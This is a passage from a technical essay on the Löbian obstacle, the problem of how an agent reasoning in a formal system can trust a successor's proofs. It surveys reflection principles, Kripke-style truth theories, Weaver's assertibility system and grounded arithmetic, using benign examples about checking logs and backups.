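This fix fails for "reflectively coherent trust", the step from "each case is provable" to "all cases hold". Let R(n) be "the number n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in F". F proves that every R(n) is provable, because if n does not code such a proof, a calculation shows this, and if it does, F proves everything. But F can't conclude that R(n) holds for every n, because that would be a proof of its own consistency. Weaver concludes that no consistent system with arithmetic and a listable set of axioms can always make this step. Likewise, an agent might prove that, for every future day, F proves that day's log is clean, but be unable to prove that the log will always be clean.

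"Disjunctive trust" arises when the agent has proved "S or □S". Suppose S is the sentence "the backup is complete", and a green light comes on only if a direct comparison finds the backup complete or the assistant has found a proof that it is. If the light is on, S should be true either way. But the agent may be unable to prove either S or □S on its own, and its rule covers only those two sentences, not their disjunction.

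Weaver shows that it is unsafe to go further and let the agent ignore the word "provable" altogether when it decides what a theorem permits. Ordinary arithmetic proves "if arithmetic proves its own consistency, then it proves 0 = 1". Dropping "proves" from both halves of this theorem gives "if arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which amounts to the false claim that arithmetic is inconsistent.

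### Why a partial truth predicate does not help

The agent with the green light seems to need a truth predicate. With one, it could reason that S is met if S holds, and also if F proves S, because everything F proves is met. But a predicate restricted to the original language covers only proofs in the original system, and the assistant's proof may itself use the word "met". Weaver considers a partial predicate like Kripke's and finds it no better, because adding it to F produces a larger system F⁺, to which Löb's theorem also applies.

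The theorem applies because a program can still list the axioms and because sentences about proofs still obey classical logic. Both conditions hold for KF, the classical theory of Kripke's gaps, and for PKF, its partial counterpart. "PKF proves S" is a statement of arithmetic, so it has no gap. If S is an ordinary claim about the log, no line of Löb's proof has a gap, and PKF can use classical logic throughout.

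The agent also can't avoid Löb's theorem by stating its trust as a rule of inference from □S to S instead of as a conditional. Since □S is always true or false, this rule yields the sentence "not □S, or S" in PKF, and Löb's theorem applies again.

Giving up the list of axioms would avoid the theorem, but an agent that is a program can only use axioms that a program can list. Changing the logic of arithmetic is a more serious option. Grounded arithmetic is an attempt to do this, and it leaves some arithmetical sentences undefined.

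### True axioms and rules that preserve truth

There is a tempting argument that any agent with a truth predicate could use to vouch for its own system:

1. Every axiom of F is met.
2. Every rule of F leads from met sentences only to met sentences.
3. So everything F proves is met, by induction on the length of the proof.
4. 0 = 1 is not met.
5. So F does not prove 0 = 1.

A stronger system can use this argument to prove a weaker one consistent, but Gödel's second theorem prevents a consistent F from using it to prove its own consistency, so some step must be unavailable to F. In 2006, Field examined which step fails. Davey (2021) reports in *A Note on the Unprovability of Consistency in Formal Theories of Truth* that many of the theories Field considered prove that one of their axioms is false or that one of their rules does not preserve truth.

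In KF, the first line fails. Applied to the liar sentence D, KF's axiom against gluts implies that D and "not D" are not both met. By KF's rules for "not" and "and", that statement is met only if D or "not D" is met, and KF proves that neither is. So KF proves that its own axiom is not met. The agent can't fix this by adding a rule for inferring "S is met" from S, because that rule is inconsistent with the axiom, as *Truth and Feasible Reducibility* (2019) points out.

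Theories other than KF have this problem too. Schwarz's *Truth, Field, Montague, and Robinson Arithmetic* discusses an observation of Montague's that Field uses. Suppose a theory contains the schema "if S is true, then S", along with the principles that truth is closed under modus ponens (the step from S and "if S then R" to R) and that the theorems of logic are true. The theory then proves that some instances of its own schema are untrue.

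In such a theory, an agent that checked a successor's rules by whether they preserve truth would also reject a proof it relies on and approve an inference that leads to error. Field observes in *What is Logical Validity?* that a believer in gaps of this kind proves that the liar is not true, but must call the proof invalid because its conclusion is untrue according to the theory. The inference from "the liar is not true" to "'the liar is not true' is true" passes the same test, though the believer accepts its premise and rejects its conclusion.

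A classical theory with gluts has trouble with the second line. Suppose we replace KF's axiom against gluts with the axiom that every sentence or its negation is met. Then D and "not D" are both met, and so is "if D, then 0 = 1", understood as "not D, or 0 = 1". Modus ponens leads from D and this conditional to 0 = 1, which is not met, so the theory proves that one of its own rules does not preserve truth. Some systems based on Priest's logic LP do prove themselves sound, but in those systems this assurance is compatible with a proof of 0 = 1.

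In theories with transparent truth and a stronger "if", such as Field's, an agent can use the rules but can't say that they preserve truth. Curry's sentence X, "If X is met, then 0 = 1", shows why. The agent can reason from X to 0 = 1, which is a good reason not to accept X. But if it asserts that this reasoning preserves truth, it asserts "if X is met, then '0 = 1' is met". By transparency this is X itself, and 0 = 1 follows. The difficulty in PKF is simpler, because the general statement that a rule preserves truth is undefined when one of its instances is undefined, just like the policy about sub-plans.

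Field concludes that calling an inference valid is a way of accepting a constraint on belief, not a claim about truth. Someone who fully believes the premises should fully believe the conclusion. For partial beliefs, the degree of belief in the conclusion should be at least the sum of the degrees of belief in the n premises, minus n − 1. Two premises believed to degree 0.9 therefore require a degree of belief of at least 0.8 in the conclusion. An agent can reasonably treat a successor's argument this way once it can see the premises. But a hundred premises believed to degree 0.99 give a lower bound of zero, and the agent can't apply the constraint to a proof whose premises it doesn't know.

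Field does allow that valid arguments preserve truth when their premises are unproblematically true. This covers most reasoning about files and deletions, but not everything F can prove, because a proof about files may have intermediate steps that contain "met".

Davey argues that Field overlooked an attractive class of theories that reject none of their own axioms or rules but can't prove that all their axioms are true. Davey constructs one that contains arithmetic, with induction for statements about truth, and states that its rules preserve truth and that 0 = 1 is not true. For each axiom, it also has a second axiom stating that the first is true, a third stating that the second is true, and so on. The theory can therefore prove lines 2 and 4 of the tempting argument and every instance of line 1, but not line 1 itself.

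Davey blames the infinite number of axioms. If there were finitely many, one could combine the separate statements that each is true into a single statement within the theory and finish the argument. This fits Heck's (2015) result that adding a theory of truth to a finitely axiomatized theory has roughly the same effect as adding a statement that the original theory is consistent.

An agent that reasons in Davey's theory can vouch for any proof it is shown, because each proof uses only finitely many axioms. It can't vouch for proofs it hasn't seen. Reflectively coherent trust failed at the same step, from each case to all cases. A designer might add "every axiom of this theory is true". If that statement covers itself, the theory proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. If it covers only the old axioms, the result is a stronger theory in which the agent can vouch for the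 old one.

### Adding trust one step at a time

The agent can still move from one system to a stronger one. Let F₁ be F plus the reflection principle for F, in the form "for every n, if F proves S(n), then S(n)". An agent that reasons in F₁ can handle all four of Weaver's situations as long as the proofs involved are in F. If it knows that F proves each case, it can infer that all cases hold, and from "S or F proves S" it can infer S.

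F₁ does not prove that its own proofs are sound, so the next system, F₂, adds reflection for F₁. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* notes that this process can continue into the transfinite. The "Global Reflection Principle" is the single sentence that everything a system proves is true, and the entry describes it as the most natural and full expression of soundness.

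Why should the agent accept each new step? Many philosophers and logicians think that anyone who accepts a theory is already implicitly committed to its soundness. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, derive such a commitment from two assumptions, stated here for theories of arithmetic:

- Invariance: if a fast program can turn every proof in one theory into a proof of the same sentence in another, and a certain weak theory of arithmetic can verify this, then the commitments of the first theory are among those of the second.
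- Reflection: if the weak theory can verify that S(n) is an axiom for every number n, then "for every n, S(n)" is among the commitments.

For any particular numbers p and n, F can prove "if p codes a proof of S(n), then S(n)", because F proves S(n) if p does code such a proof, and can check that p doesn't if it doesn't. A new version of F can take all these conditionals as axioms. By the reflection assumption, the new version is committed to the general statement that for all p and n, if p codes a proof of S(n), then S(n), which is the reflection principle for F. The two versions prove the same sentences, and a fast program can translate their proofs, so by invariance the original F has the same commitment.

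Neither assumption is strong on its own. Invariance holds even if a theory is committed only to itself, and for ordinary axiom systems the reflection assumption adds no new theorems in the original language. Someone who doubts F can object that the reflection assumption already allows the inference from each case to all cases. But it allows this only where all the cases are axioms, and it would be odd to accept infinitely many axioms of one form while doubting that all of them hold.

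The argument therefore gives an agent that accepts F a good reason to move to F₁, but no reason to think that any system in the sequence can justify trust in itself. Łełyk and Nicolai also show that the theorems of F₁ satisfy both assumptions, so applying the argument once commits the agent to nothing beyond F₁.

Partial logic makes this climb easier to describe. KF proves D and also proves that D is not met, so it refutes the global principle "everything KF proves is met", and the principle can't be consistently added to KF. The corresponding principle for PKF, "everything PKF proves is met", is true at every fixed point, because for any sentence S, either PKF doesn't prove S, which is an arithmetical fact, or it does, and then S is met. A designer can add this principle to PKF, and the agent can then state its trust in PKF as a single commitment that is itself met.

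Reflection also restores some of PKF's missing strength. PKF can prove that it has transfinite induction up to ωⁿ for every number n, so adding a reflection principle for inferences gives induction up to the limit, ω^ω, which PKF lacks. But the result is again a new system, stronger than the PKF it endorses. Partial logic lets the agent say more clearly which weaker system it trusts, but doesn't let it trust a system as strong as its own.

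### Successors of decreasing strength

The obvious way to use these systems is for each agent to approve a successor that reasons one level lower. An agent that reasons in F₁₀ can approve a successor that acts on proofs in F₉, which can approve one that uses F₈. After ten handovers, the agent in charge reasons in F and can no longer approve any successor in this way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regarded this loss of strength as a serious defect, since an agent should not have to weaken its logic every time it improves itself. Starting at a transfinite level lets the agent postpone choosing how many handovers remain, but they still run out because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

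One of their workarounds is an infinite sequence of systems T₀, T₁, T₂, …, designed so that each proves the reflection principle for the next. Tₙ consists of arithmetic plus a schema with one instance for each sentence: if no number below n codes a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. If ZFC is consistent, Tₙ can verify this condition by calculation for any particular n, and so it proves the reflection principle for Tₙ₊₁.

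The sequence is consistent if ZFC is. If ZFC contained a contradiction, the condition would fail from some n onwards, the sequence would end in plain arithmetic, and T₀ would be sound. This reasoning can be formalized in ZFC, so ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent". If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC would prove that too, and would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out if ZFC is consistent.

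The drawback is that every Tₙ proves the falsehood that ZFC is inconsistent. This does no harm for some standards. A consistent system with arithmetic never wrongly proves that no step of a program deletes a file, because if some step did, the system could also prove that by calculation and would contradict itself. But such a system might wrongly prove that a backup program will eventually finish.

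Another workaround, parametric polymorphism, uses the same system for every successor. Let H be arithmetic with a name k for an unspecified number and the principle that if k is greater than 0 and H proves something about k, then it also holds of k − 1. By induction, H is sound whichever number k stands for. When k is 0, the principle holds trivially. If every theorem is true when k stands for some number n, then the principle is true when k stands for n + 1, and so is every theorem.

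Suppose each version of the agent acts only after proving in H that the log will stay clean for k days. Today's agent knows that tomorrow's will have such a proof, so it can infer that the log will stay clean for k − 1 days from tomorrow. If its own action also keeps the log clean today, the total is k days, and the agent can approve a successor that uses exactly the same system and rule. Someone who sees that H is sound for every value of k can conclude that the log will stay clean forever, but the agent can't, because k is one fixed number for it and it has no way to generalize from k to all numbers.

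This method improves on the descending sequence by weakening what each agent must prove about the future, and it doesn't use truth-value gaps. A designer has to phrase every standard in terms of k, which is natural for "the log stays clean" but harder for a goal without a deadline.

### Can a theory prove its own consistency after all?

Whittle (2017), in *Proving Unprovability*, thinks that philosophers have overstated Gödel's second theorem. Tarski's theorem once seemed to show that no reasonable language could contain its own truth predicate, until Kripke and others built such languages by giving up some expected principles. Whittle does the same for provability. He starts with an accepted theory and adds a new word, "provable", which he intends to mean "provable in the extended theory". Call the extended theory U. It contains the following:

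- From S, infer "S is provable".
- From "not S", infer "S is not provable".
- Whatever follows logically from provable sentences is provable.

Since U proves that 0 = 1 is false, it proves that 0 = 1 is not provable. A sentence and its negation together imply 0 = 1, so U also proves that no sentence and its negation are both provable, which is a statement of U's consistency. Whittle uses a construction close to Kripke's supervaluations to show that everything U proves is true on the intended meaning of "provable", as long as the original theory is true.

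Gödel's proof does not apply because U lacks the principle "if S is provable, then 'S is provable' is provable" (P3 in the proof of Löb's theorem). Whittle grants that this principle is desirable but argues that no theory about its own provability can have everything one would want. He compares this to Kripke's languages, which contain truth predicates even though they lack some expected principles about truth.

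The result is correct, and it is a fair reply to the claim that no theory can state and prove its own consistency in any form. But it doesn't help the agent. By inspecting its successor's program, the agent learns that some number codes a proof in U of "this action is safe". To use this, U would have to connect the arithmetical statement with its new word "provable". If U proved that whatever has a coded proof is provable in Whittle's sense, it would also prove, from "0 = 1 is not provable", that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1, and Gödel's theorem would apply in its usual form. Even with the connection, the agent would need the step from "S is provable" to S, which U doesn't have as a general principle.

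U's proof of its own consistency is also weak evidence that U is consistent. Whittle justifies the rule from "not S" to "S is not provable" by pointing out that U is consistent. An inconsistent theory with the same rule would prove the same statement about itself.

Whittle describes two further theories that come closer to what one might expect of provability. One satisfies all the conditions used in Gödel's proof, but it can express little about the syntax of its own language, which an agent needs to describe in order to inspect a successor's proofs. The other proves that the sentence "This sentence is not provable" is not provable. To avoid proving the sentence itself, it must sometimes prove a conjunction without proving both of its parts, so a supervisor who is told "A and B" could not assume that the agent can prove A and can prove B.

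### Trust as a belief about the logic

The post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the agent should not try to prove that F is sound. Whether F is sound depends on what its symbols refer to, and nothing in F fixes that. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling may reason without error and still reach false conclusions about the game. Every reasoner must therefore believe, without proof, that its logic fits the world. According to the post, once the agent believes this about F, it can accept a proof in F from any source, and this removes the Löbian obstacle.

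A commenter replied that this produces a new system, F plus the belief that F is sound. The agent can now trust successors that use only F, but not successors that share its belief, so it cannot trust itself. The post's author answered that the agent only needs to trust the successor's proofs, which are in F, and need not consider what else the successor believes.

The answer works for a successor that only acts on proofs in F, but such a successor can't approve a further successor without reading every proof. If it shares the original agent's belief about F and acts on that belief, its decisions no longer rest on proofs in F alone, and the original agent's belief no longer covers them. The agent could adopt the stronger belief that F *and this very belief* are sound. The commenter pointed out that a system that takes such a statement as an axiom proves its own soundness and so is almost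 always inconsistent. If the agent holds the belief without using it in its reasoning, the belief doesn't affect which successors it approves, and the commenter repeatedly asked what the agent would do differently.

The post is more persuasive when it treats soundness as a hypothesis that the agent holds with less than full confidence, tests against experience and revises when its predictions fail. Such an agent no longer acts only on proof. It can rely on a successor as people rely on their own later judgement, but it must then account for the small risks of error that requiring proof was meant to remove.

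## Can the agent ask whether a claim is justified instead of whether it is true?

Weaver, who described the four trust problems, proposed solving them with assertibility, a predicate weaker than truth. A sentence is assertible if there is a conclusive argument for it, one that would compel any rational reasoner to accept it. In mathematics such an argument is a proof, but not necessarily in one fixed formal system. For example, anyone who knows that a formal system F is sound has a conclusive argument that F is consistent, although F can't prove it. Weaver (2015), in *A consistent formal system which verifies its own consistency*, infers that no formal system captures assertibility exactly. A system known to be sound fails to prove at least one assertible sentence, the statement of its own consistency, and a system not known to be sound may prove sentences that aren't assertible.

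### The axioms

Just(S) means "S is assertible". Like "met", "assertible" applies to the codes of sentences, including sentences that contain "assertible". In the table, "∨" means "or", "∀n" means "for every number n" and "∃n" means "for some number n".

| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| Just(S ∧ R) ↔ Just(S) ∧ Just(R) | "S and R" is assertible if and only if both halves are. |
| Just(S ∨ R) ↔ Just(S) ∨ Just(R) | "S or R" is assertible if and only if at least one half is. |
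| Just(S → R) → (Just(S) → Just(R)) | What follows assertibly from an assertible sentence is assertible. |
| Just(∀n S(n)) ↔ ∀n Just(S(n)) | A generalisation is assertible if and only if every instance is. |
| ∃n Just(S(n)) → Just(∃n S(n)) | If some instance is assertible, so is "there is an instance". |
| S → Just(S) | If S, then S is assertible. |

Weaver calls the last axiom "capture", and reads "if S, then R" constructively, as the claim that one can turn any proof of S into a proof of R. Capture is easy to defend on this reading, because an argument counts as a proof only if one can recognise it as a proof. Whoever has a proof of S can therefore also see that S has a proof. Without the constructive reading, capture looks false, because there might be truths that nobody can justify.

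The converse, Just(S) → S, is called "release". To defend it, one would have to turn any proof that "p proves S" into a proof of S. Weaver (2011) points out in *Truth and the liar paradox* that the obvious method, using p itself as the proof of S, works only if p does prove S whenever someone has proved that it does, which is itself a case of release. Accepting release would mean accepting that all proofs are sound, including those that use release. A reasoner who has actually proved Just(S) may still assert S, because this relies only on that proof. Some of Weaver's systems therefore allow release as a rule of inference, but the one he designed for agents leaves it out.

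Weaver also drops the law of excluded middle, "S or not S", for sentences about assertibility, because an argument's validity can depend on the validity of another argument, or on its own. Let M be the sentence "Argument p does not prove M", and let p be the argument "By inspection, p does not prove M". If p proved M, it would prove a falsehood, so it seems p does not prove M. But if inspection can establish this, p is a good argument for M. Weaver concludes that "p proves M" may have no definite truth value. He therefore uses intuitionistic logic, in which "not S" means "if S, then 0 = 1", and "not not S" does not imply S. Excluded middle still holds for sentences of pure arithmetic.

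Weaver (2011), in *The semantic conception of proof*, accepts the axiom about generalisations in the case of numbers only if a proof may be infinitely long, so that one can join the proofs of all the instances. Excluded middle and capture also imply that, for every arithmetical sentence, either it or its negation is assertible. So a sentence may be assertible even if no agent could read its justification.

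### A liar sentence that the system refutes

Replacing "met" with "assertible" in commitment D gives D*, the sentence "D* is not assertible". The agent can reason as follows:

1. D* ↔ ¬Just(D*), by the diagonal lemma.
2. D* → Just(D*), by capture.
3. ¬D*, from 1 and 2, because D* would imply both that it is assertible and that it is not.
4. Just(¬D*), from 3 by capture.

The agent has refuted D* and can also call the refutation assertible. This is an advantage over reasoning in KF, where an agent asserts D but must add that D is not met. There is no contradiction, because the falsity of D* does not imply that D* is not assertible. It follows only that if D* were assertible, 0 = 1 would be too, since both D* and its negation would be assertible.

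With release, the agent could infer from line 3 that D* is not assertible. But that is D* itself, so the agent would have proved both D* and its negation. Excluded middle would cause a different problem. Either D* is assertible, in which case 0 = 1 is assertible, or it is not, in which case D* holds and contradicts line 3. In both cases the agent could conclude that 0 = 1 is assertible. This is not yet a contradiction, but an agent that acts on whatever is assertible may now do anything.

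Even without these principles, the agent can refute the claim that 0 = 1 is not assertible, which is disturbing. Suppose 0 = 1 is not assertible. Then D* is not assertible either, so D* holds, which contradicts line 3. In classical logic, this refutation would mean that 0 = 1 *is* assertible. In intuitionistic logic, it means only that assuming 0 = 1 is not assertible leads to a contradiction. Weaver compares this to the fact that if ordinary arithmetic proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1.

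Other constructive logicians avoid this conclusion, but only by leaving out self-reference. In *Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic*, Artemov and Protopopescu (2014) accept "if S, then S is known" and reject the converse. One of their reasons is that someone whose bag has been cut open knows that a thief took the wallet but can't identify the thief, which a constructive proof would require. They do hold that no falsehood is known. Their "known" is an operator, so their language has no sentence that means "this sentence is not known". If it had one, their axioms would be inconsistent, by the argument just given.

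### How the system endorses itself

Let FJ be the system that consists of F, the axioms for "assertible", induction and logical axioms for the enlarged language, and one further axiom stating that all the axioms listed so far are assertible. FJ can then carry out most of the tempting argument by which an agent might vouch for its own system, with "assertible" in place of "met":

1. Every axiom of FJ is assertible. The further axiom states this for all the others, and capture gives it for the further axiom itself.
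2. The rule of inference leads from assertible sentences only to assertible ones, by the axioms for "if" and "every".
3. So everything FJ proves is assertible, by induction on the length of the proof.

Davey's theory of truth could prove each of its axioms true individually, but it could not prove that all of them were true. FJ can safely take that further step because the argument now fails later, at the claim that 0 = 1 is not assertible.

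FJ also proves that its own consistency is assertible. For each number n, it can prove that FJ proves "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in FJ". By line 3, each of these sentences is assertible, and by the axiom for "every", so is the generalisation that FJ is consistent. This does not conflict with Gödel's second theorem, because without release FJ can't go from there to proving that it is consistent.

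These endorsements would be worthless if FJ proved that false sentences were assertible. Weaver proves that if F is sound and S is a false sentence of arithmetic, then FJ does not prove S, "S is assertible", "it is assertible that S is assertible", or any further repetition.

The proof builds, in stages, a set of rejected sentences that FJ never proves. Stage 0 rejects every false equation but no sentence of the form Just(S). Each later stage rejects Just(S) if the stage before it rejected S. A stage rejects "S and R" if it rejects either half, and "S or R" if it rejects both. It rejects "if S, then R" if that stage or an earlier one rejects R but not S. "Every" and "some" work like "and" and "or". Rejected sentences stay rejected, and Weaver checks that no stage rejects an axiom. If a stage rejects R, it also rejects either S or "if S, then R", so no inference leads from unrejected sentences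 to a rejected one. FJ therefore proves no rejected sentence. The rejected sentences include all false arithmetical sentences at stage 0, the claims that they are assertible at stage 1, and so on.

The proof requires soundness, which is a stronger assumption than consistency. Let F be ordinary arithmetic plus the false axiom that ordinary arithmetic is inconsistent. This F is consistent, but FJ proves that ordinary arithmetic, and hence FJ, proves 0 = 1. FJ also proves that whatever FJ proves is assertible, so it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

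### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver adds a "box rule" for action, under which "S is assertible" permits any action that S permits. This covers all four trust problems. When an assistant reports a proof of S in FJ, or the agent works out that it could prove S itself, S is assertible and the agent may take the actions that S permits. If the agent knows that FJ proves every instance of a generalisation, then every instance is assertible, and so is the generalisation. The agent can also infer that S is assertible from "S or FJ proves S", because this follows in either case.

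*Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency*, a 2014 interview by MIRI, a research institute that studies such agents, describes Weaver's example of the last problem. An engineer has shown that a spaceship won't explode if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and that if the hypothesis is false, there is a *proof* that the ship won't explode. The engineer doesn't need to know which case holds, because "the ship won't explode" is assertible in both.

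Deleting "provable" from the agent's theorems would be unsafe, and the rule doesn't let the agent do it. The axioms don't let the agent turn a conditional between two provability claims into a single assertible conditional.

A successor that acts on its own needs more trust than an assistant that only reports theorems, because the agent must approve its decisions in advance. Weaver handles this by varying how many times "it is assertible that" may stand in front of the goal. Suppose the agent accepts nine repetitions and builds a successor that acts only after proving the goal with eight. If the agent knows that the successor will act, it knows that FJ proves the goal with eight repetitions. The goal with nine then follows from FJ's endorsement of its theorems, and that is enough for the agent. The successor can build another that needs seven. All of them reason in FJ, so their logic doesn't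 weaken as it did in the descending sequence of systems, but the permitted repetitions still run out.

So that the process can continue forever, Weaver starts from an unspecified number κ that can be reduced by 1 endlessly. No ordinary number allows this, but adding such a κ causes no contradiction, because any single proof uses only finitely many of the reductions. In the interview he cites a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong that only nonstandard solutions of this kind are possible. An agent free to hand its goal to an exact copy might never achieve it, because each copy could hand it on again. Weaver felt that the usual statement of the problem left out something essential, and he preferred parametric polymorphism among the existing approaches.

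### Is assertibility enough?

The agent can't infer "this action is safe" from "this action is assertibly safe". Löb's theorem still applies to FJ, and Weaver says in the interview that the rule for action is a way of "finessing" it. A designer has to decide that assertibility is good enough. The reason to think so is a theorem that if F is sound, FJ proves no arithmetical falsehood to be assertible. The agent can't prove that F is sound, and it even refutes the statement that 0 = 1 is not assertible, so only someone outside the system can confirm that its criterion for action is reliable.

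The box rule makes the agent act as if it reasoned in a stronger system. For example, it may do whatever the consistency of FJ would permit, although it can't prove that FJ is consistent. This is close to adding a reflection principle, except that the extra strength comes from the rule for action instead of the axioms. The advantage is that the agent can apply the rule to proofs in its own system, whereas an agent with a reflection principle for F can apply that principle only to proofs in F.

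Weaver's reply to the more basic worry, that a conclusive justification of a falsehood is absurd, is that "outrageous" does not entail "false". People keep adding axioms to mathematics, and nothing outside mathematics guarantees that the axioms will stay consistent. Anyone who rules out a justified falsehood accepts a case of release, and can then derive a real contradiction from D*. This is a good defence of leaving release out, but it does not give the agent a positive reason to rely on what is assertible. The designer's belief in F provides that reason, and it is the same kind of trust that people show when they accept a system and then accept its consistency.

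The agent also can't report that a justification is missing. If 0 = 1 were assertible, every sentence would be, so FJ refutes "S is not assertible" for every S. Suppose the agent replaces "met" with "assertible" throughout its list. If its axioms record that the log is clean, it can prove A and B. It can also prove C by Löb's theorem, because FJ's endorsement of its theorems implies "if C is provable, then C". It refutes D. It can prove neither E nor its negation, even if the log contains a deletion. In that case, it can still tell its supervisor that A is false, but not that A is unassertible.

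### Truth for sentences that are meaningful

Assertibility can be used alongside truth. *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (Weaver, 2025) combines the three notions in a system called ATM. Tarski's schema can explain what it means for a sentence S to be true only if S already has a meaning. In ATM, therefore, if S is meaningful, the schema for S is assertible, and if S is not meaningful, "S is not true" is assertible. A compound sentence is meaningful if and only if its parts are. Every assertible sentence is meaningful, as is every sentence whose use of "true" is not circular.

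Now let "met" mean "true" again, so that D says that D is not true. If D is meaningful, the schema for D is assertible, so 0 = 1 is assertible. If D is not meaningful, then "D is not true" is assertible. But that sentence is D, so D is meaningful, which is a contradiction. ATM thus refutes "D is not meaningful" without proving that D is meaningful. Weaver holds that nobody can sensibly ask whether D is true until it is settled whether D has a meaning, and that leaving this open avoids the contradiction.

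Adding a new category usually creates a revenge problem, such as a sentence that says it is either meaningless or not true. Weaver's consistency proof covers all self-referential sentences in ATM's language, so this one doesn't make ATM inconsistent. But the proof also shows that ATM never classifies any sentence as meaningless, so a supervisor learns no more from it about what is wrong with D than from Kripke's least fixed point.

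For each of its theorems, ATM also proves that the theorem is meaningful, assertible and true, so an agent using ATM could always call its assertions true. But ATM has no quantifiers or arithmetic, and an agent needs both to describe a successor's proofs. Weaver's *Truth and meaningfulness* gives axioms for a version with quantifiers. Neither version closes the gap between justification and truth. For a meaningful claim such as A, "A is true" is equivalent to A, so inferring "A is true" from "A is assertible" is equivalent to release, the step from "A is assertible" to A.

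## Does it help to define truth by computation?

Löb's theorem applies to KF and PKF, the axiom systems for Kripke's gaps, because every arithmetical sentence in them is true or false. That includes "PKF proves S", even when S has no truth value. Between 2024 and 2026, the computer scientist Bryan Ford and colleagues developed grounded arithmetic, a family of systems in which arithmetical sentences can also lack a truth value. Every sentence in these systems is a computation. It is true if it halts with the answer "true", false if it halts with "false", and has no truth value if it never halts.

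On the agent's list, A is a program that reads tomorrow's log, and B runs A. C runs itself, so it never halts. D runs itself in order to reverse the result, so it never halts either. E runs all five programs in parallel, including itself, and halts with "false" as soon as one of them does. A single deletion in the log makes E halt with "false" even though C and D never halt, but if the log shows no deletions, E runs forever.

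These are also the verdicts of Kripke's least fixed point. Ford (2026) suggested in a March 2026 talk, *Inhabiting Kripke's truth via a working paracomplete formal arithmetic*, that truth in Kripke's sense may be equivalent to halting. That works for the list but not for claims about all numbers. Kripke's construction makes such a claim true whenever every instance is true, and no computation can check infinitely many instances one by one.

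### Proving first that a sentence has a value

The approach began with *Reasoning Around Paradox with Grounded Deduction* (Ford, 2024), which argued that a logic apparently can't combine full consistency, the law of excluded middle ("S or not S") and unrestricted recursive definitions. Classical logic restricts the definitions. *Formalizing Paradoxes in Grounded Arithmetic using Isabelle/HOL* (Srikanth and Ford, 2026) gives the example of a function bad(x) defined as bad(x) + 1. If a classical system accepted this definition, subtracting bad(x) from both sides would give 0 = 1. Grounded arithmetic accepts the definition, but bad(x) never halts, so there is no number to subtract. Even "bad(x) = bad(x)" is unprovable, because "a = a" means that a halts with a number.

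Ford calls the guiding principle "habeas quid", mock Latin for the rule that one must have a thing before using it. Bobrow, Ford and Milenković (2025), in *Have a thing?*, apply it to two familiar rules of inference:

| Rule | Classical form | What the agent must prove first |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | If supposing S leads to a contradiction, conclude "not S". | "S or not S" |
| Implication | If supposing S leads to R, conclude "if S, then R". | "S or not S" |

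In classical logic the extra requirement would be pointless, because "S or not S" holds for every S. In grounded arithmetic "S or not S" means that S has a truth value, and the agent has to prove it.

Define D as "not D". The liar argument supposes D, derives "not D", and concludes that D is false. Grounded arithmetic blocks that conclusion by requiring the agent to prove "D or not D" first. The only apparent way to do so is to prove D or prove "not D", and the argument was supposed to supply one of those proofs.

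The premise added to the implication rule blocks Curry's paradox in a similar way. Let X be defined as "if X, then 0 = 1":

1. Suppose X.
2. If X, then 0 = 1, from 1 by the definition of X.
3. 0 = 1, from 1 and 2.
4. If X, then 0 = 1, from 1–3 by the implication rule, no longer supposing X.
5. X, from 4 by the definition.
6. 0 = 1, from 4 and 5.

Intuitionistic logic lacks excluded middle but has the classical implication rule, so this argument is still valid in it. In grounded arithmetic, line 4 requires a proof that X has a value, and the agent has none. The agent may still use an assumption any number of times, and X and its definition remain interchangeable. PKF restricts conditionals in much the same way, but only sentences containing "met" can lack a value in PKF.

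These blocked proofs don't rule out another argument that gives D or X a value. Srikanth and Ford do so by counting steps. If D halted after some number of steps, the D inside its definition would have to halt after fewer, and the one inside that after fewer still. Step counts can't decrease forever, so D never halts. The same argument covers C.

Srikanth and Ford extend the result to Curry sentences with any consequent, but it doesn't hold for all of them. If X is the sentence "if X, then 0 = 0", X is true, because it means "not X, or 0 = 0", and 0 = 0 is true. The result does hold when the consequent is 0 = 1. X could then come out true only if it had come out false in fewer steps, and false only if it had come out true in fewer steps. The number of steps can't decrease forever, so X never comes out true or false.

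The agent gains freedom to define its checks. Two versions of the agent that audit each other can be programs that call each other from separate files. Current proof assistants, which are programs for writing and checking formal proofs, generally require such definitions to appear together, with a proof that they halt. In grounded arithmetic, the designer can postpone that proof and give it only for the inputs that matter.

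### The basic system

Bobrow and colleagues studied a minimal version called BGA, for "basic grounded arithmetic". Its only formulas are a = b and a ≠ b, where a and b are terms built from zero, successor, predecessor, a test for zero and calls to recursive definitions. Using the proof assistant Isabelle and more than 35,000 lines of code, they proved that BGA is consistent, that all its theorems are true, and that every true formula is a theorem, a property called semantic completeness. BGA can express every computation a computer can carry out.

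The completeness proof works by induction on the number of steps in the computation. Each step of a halting computation matches one of BGA's rules, so one can build a proof of the result by retracing the steps.

This is compatible with Gödel's first theorem, which says that a consistent classical system with arithmetic and a listable set of axioms leaves some sentence neither proved nor refuted. In classical logic, either that sentence or its negation is true, so the system misses a truth. Grounded arithmetic also leaves some sentences undecided, including D, but D and "not D" both lack a truth value, so it misses no truth by leaving them undecided.

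BGA's completeness thus comes from a narrower notion of truth rather than stronger proofs. Its truths are statements that report the result of a computation that halted, and a program can list them all. Ordinary arithmetic also proves every true statement of this kind. It is incomplete because its truths also include "this program never halts" for every program that runs forever.

### Every state meets the standard, but "all states do" has no truth value

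An agent needs to make general claims, and Reflective Grounded Arithmetic (RGA) allows this. *Computable Quantification in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, July 2026) introduced the system. In RGA, "for every n, S(n)" is true if a search through the system's own proofs finds one that establishes S(n) for an unspecified number n. It is false if the search finds a refutation of S(n) for a particular number. If the search finds neither, it continues forever and the claim has no truth value.

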